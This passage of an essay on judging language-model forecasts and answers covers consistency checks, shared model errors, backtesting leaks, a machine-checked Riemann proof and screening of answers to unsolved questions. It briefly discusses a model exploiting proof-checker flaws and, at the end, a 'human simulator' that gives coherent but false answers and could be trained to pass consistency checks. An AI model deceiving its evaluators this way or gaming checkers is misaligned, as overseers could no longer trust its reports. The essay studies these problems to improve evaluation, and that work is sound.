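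(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The table shows correlations between violation scores and Brier scores across the tested forecasters.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
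| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check was the best guide to accuracy, probably in part because it is harder to pass by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the other two checks in the table but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. However, the sample of forecasters was small, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

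Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are correlated across models. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own answers by trading against them. It became more consistent on the checks they used for the corrections, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or forecast better.

### What newer models do

Recent models pass most simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on a harder one, in which the model has to infer a hidden fact. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a paper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probability that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall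 chance should be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked the model for each number separately and compared its direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points on average. Measured in log-odds, Claude Haiku 5.5 was more than four times as inconsistent.

Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an evaluator can use this check to find doubtful answers, but it doesn't show which number to correct. When the two routes clearly disagreed, the indirect one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Haiku. The routes can also agree when there is a sizeable error. When GPT-6.1 Sol's two routes nearly matched, its direct answer was still wrong by 0.25 log-odds on average, or about 6 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of that error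 came from items that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1, using questions whose outcomes became known later.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the numbers to a consistent set | −2.8% | all |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | all |
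| Average ten runs | −6.6% | about half |
| Use a model trained to reconcile forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | over 80% |

The second method made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model's gain shrank to 2.7% when its input no longer included the reasoning behind the forecasts, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the evidence in that reasoning. Accuracy may also lead to consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

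### When models agree with each other

An evaluator can also check whether several models give the same answer to a question, but their agreement can be misleading, as *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) showed. In the study, one language model invented a concept, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one of the four options as correct. Another model then had to answer the question. One question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist.

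The 13 models matched the marked option on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The match rate rose to 86% when the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

The wording partly gives away the marked option. In the second version, that option was often the longest, and when the researchers tried a sample of the questions themselves, they scored about 35% and 55%. The models still scored much higher. Older models scored close to chance, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer ones have this in common because of their training text. An evaluator who asked several such models about the Peterson interaction could easily mistake their agreement for knowledge.

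If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

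These figures partly reflect the questions rather than the models. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss both answer 50%, so their errors are always identical. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more often than chance just because they all find the same questions hard. When the answer is unknown, an evaluator can't tell shared knowledge from shared mistakes. Disagreement is more informative, because if two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

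### Forecasts recorded before the event

When the answer to a question isn't known yet but will be in time, the evaluator sets the wording, the deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome before recording the model's forecast. The answer can't have been in the training data, because it didn't exist when the model was trained.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a live contest of this kind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could really be ahead by about 6 points. Professionals took the top four individual places.

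Results from another live benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that ForecastBench's organisers concluded in July that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters.

This is good evidence about questions like those in the contests. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we still need to learn how quickly the success fades on other kinds of question, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result will happen, so nobody will be able to compare the two outcomes. For questions about the more distant future, Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks on events due to be settled by 2028. An evaluator can score these checks immediately, but until the events are settled, the checks can only expose contradictions.

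### Tests on past events

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often ask a model to forecast past events as if it were still an earlier date. This is called backtesting. Information about the outcome can get into the test in several ways.

The model may remember what happened. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because they can't reliably identify when they learned something.

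The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 writes questions about whether various events will happen between 2024 and 2030, and keeps only those that already have an answer. If an event has happened, the answer is yes, but if it hasn't, it may still happen by 2030, so nearly every question she keeps has the answer yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions whose answer the evaluator could confirm by now, whatever it turned out to be.

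Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the evaluator restricts them to earlier dates. In one example from *Pitfalls*, a restricted search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. A model could use such a result as a clue to later events without seeing any later articles. Recording forecasts in advance avoids all of these problems.

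### A proof that a computer can check

Some answers can be checked as soon as a model proposes them. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

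The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and no person could check that by reading it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after establishing four things:

- Lean's main mathematical library states the hypothesis correctly, according to experts in Lean and number theory.
- The whole proof compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
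- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the library's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept every step.

A proof checker certifies only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms by the permitted rules. Someone must also check that the statement is the intended one and that the axioms are acceptable. If someone formalised a conjecture about even numbers above 2 but accidentally wrote "above 2 and below 2", the statement would be trivial to prove because no such numbers exist. A proof could also assume its own conclusion as an extra axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

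The checker itself might have a flaw, and a machine that searches hard for something the checker will accept might find that flaw, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers found flaws in the simulated Doom game. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof therefore come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

With these checks in place, an evaluator can trust an accepted proof regardless of how the model found it or how many attempts failed first. For the same reason, one accepted proof doesn't show how often the model's proofs are right. To estimate that, she would have to count the failures as well. Nor does an accepted proof guarantee any answer the model gives without a formal proof, even its own explanation in English of why the theorem is true. The checker can't test the model's election forecasts or its descriptions of a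 patient's immune system, because they don't come with formal proofs.

### Unsolved questions with weaker checks

Most subjects have no automatic checker like Lean. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions cover many subjects, including mathematics, physics, history and science fiction. Language models first screen each proposed answer, and human experts then review the ones that pass.

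The researchers tested the screening on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known answers. In the strictest version, two models had to approve an answer through several rounds of checks. Only 40% of the answers it approved were correct, and it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. In simpler versions, the model doing the screening tended to overrate its own answers and those of models from the same company. The ranking of the models also changed unpredictably with the screening method.

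Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the screening. Experts were able to check the answers to 91 of these questions and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist.

That is a success rate of 11%, compared with 31% for answers approved by the same kind of screening on the exam. The difference may be largely because fewer answers were right to begin with. On the exam, this screening approved about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If 13% of all answers are right, as on the exam, about 31% of the approved ones are right. If only 4% are right, the figure falls to about 11% with equally accurate screening. Approval by an imperfect checker is therefore the weakest evidence on the hardest questions. The models in the study are now old, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the same effect applies to any checker that sometimes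 approves a wrong answer.

### Questions that stay out of reach

An evaluator can test whether a model's answers contradict each other even when no later event will reveal the truth and no model can supply a proof that a computer could check. Questions of this kind include what Alice was thinking, whether aspirin stopped one person's headache, and whether the diamond is still there if a thief would leave no trace that people can recognise.

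Fluri and colleagues hoped consistency checks might help detect dishonest answers, because they assumed it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This may well work against a model that invents each answer separately. But a human simulator takes all its answers from a single model of what a person would believe, so they could be consistent even when they are false.

Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect fake. The table shows what a careful person would conclude from the video and what the predictor represents.

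| | Someone got in | The diamond is gone, if someone got in | Someone got in and the diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Honest reporter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Both rows obey the multiplication rule, apart from rounding. More checks like these wouldn't help, because a careful person's beliefs can form a complete and coherent set of probabilities, and any such set passes all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

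Real people are less coherent than the checks require, so a simulator of an ordinary person would fail some of them. If its developers trained it to pass, it could learn to imitate someone who reasons more carefully from the same video, and it would still answer that the diamond is safe.
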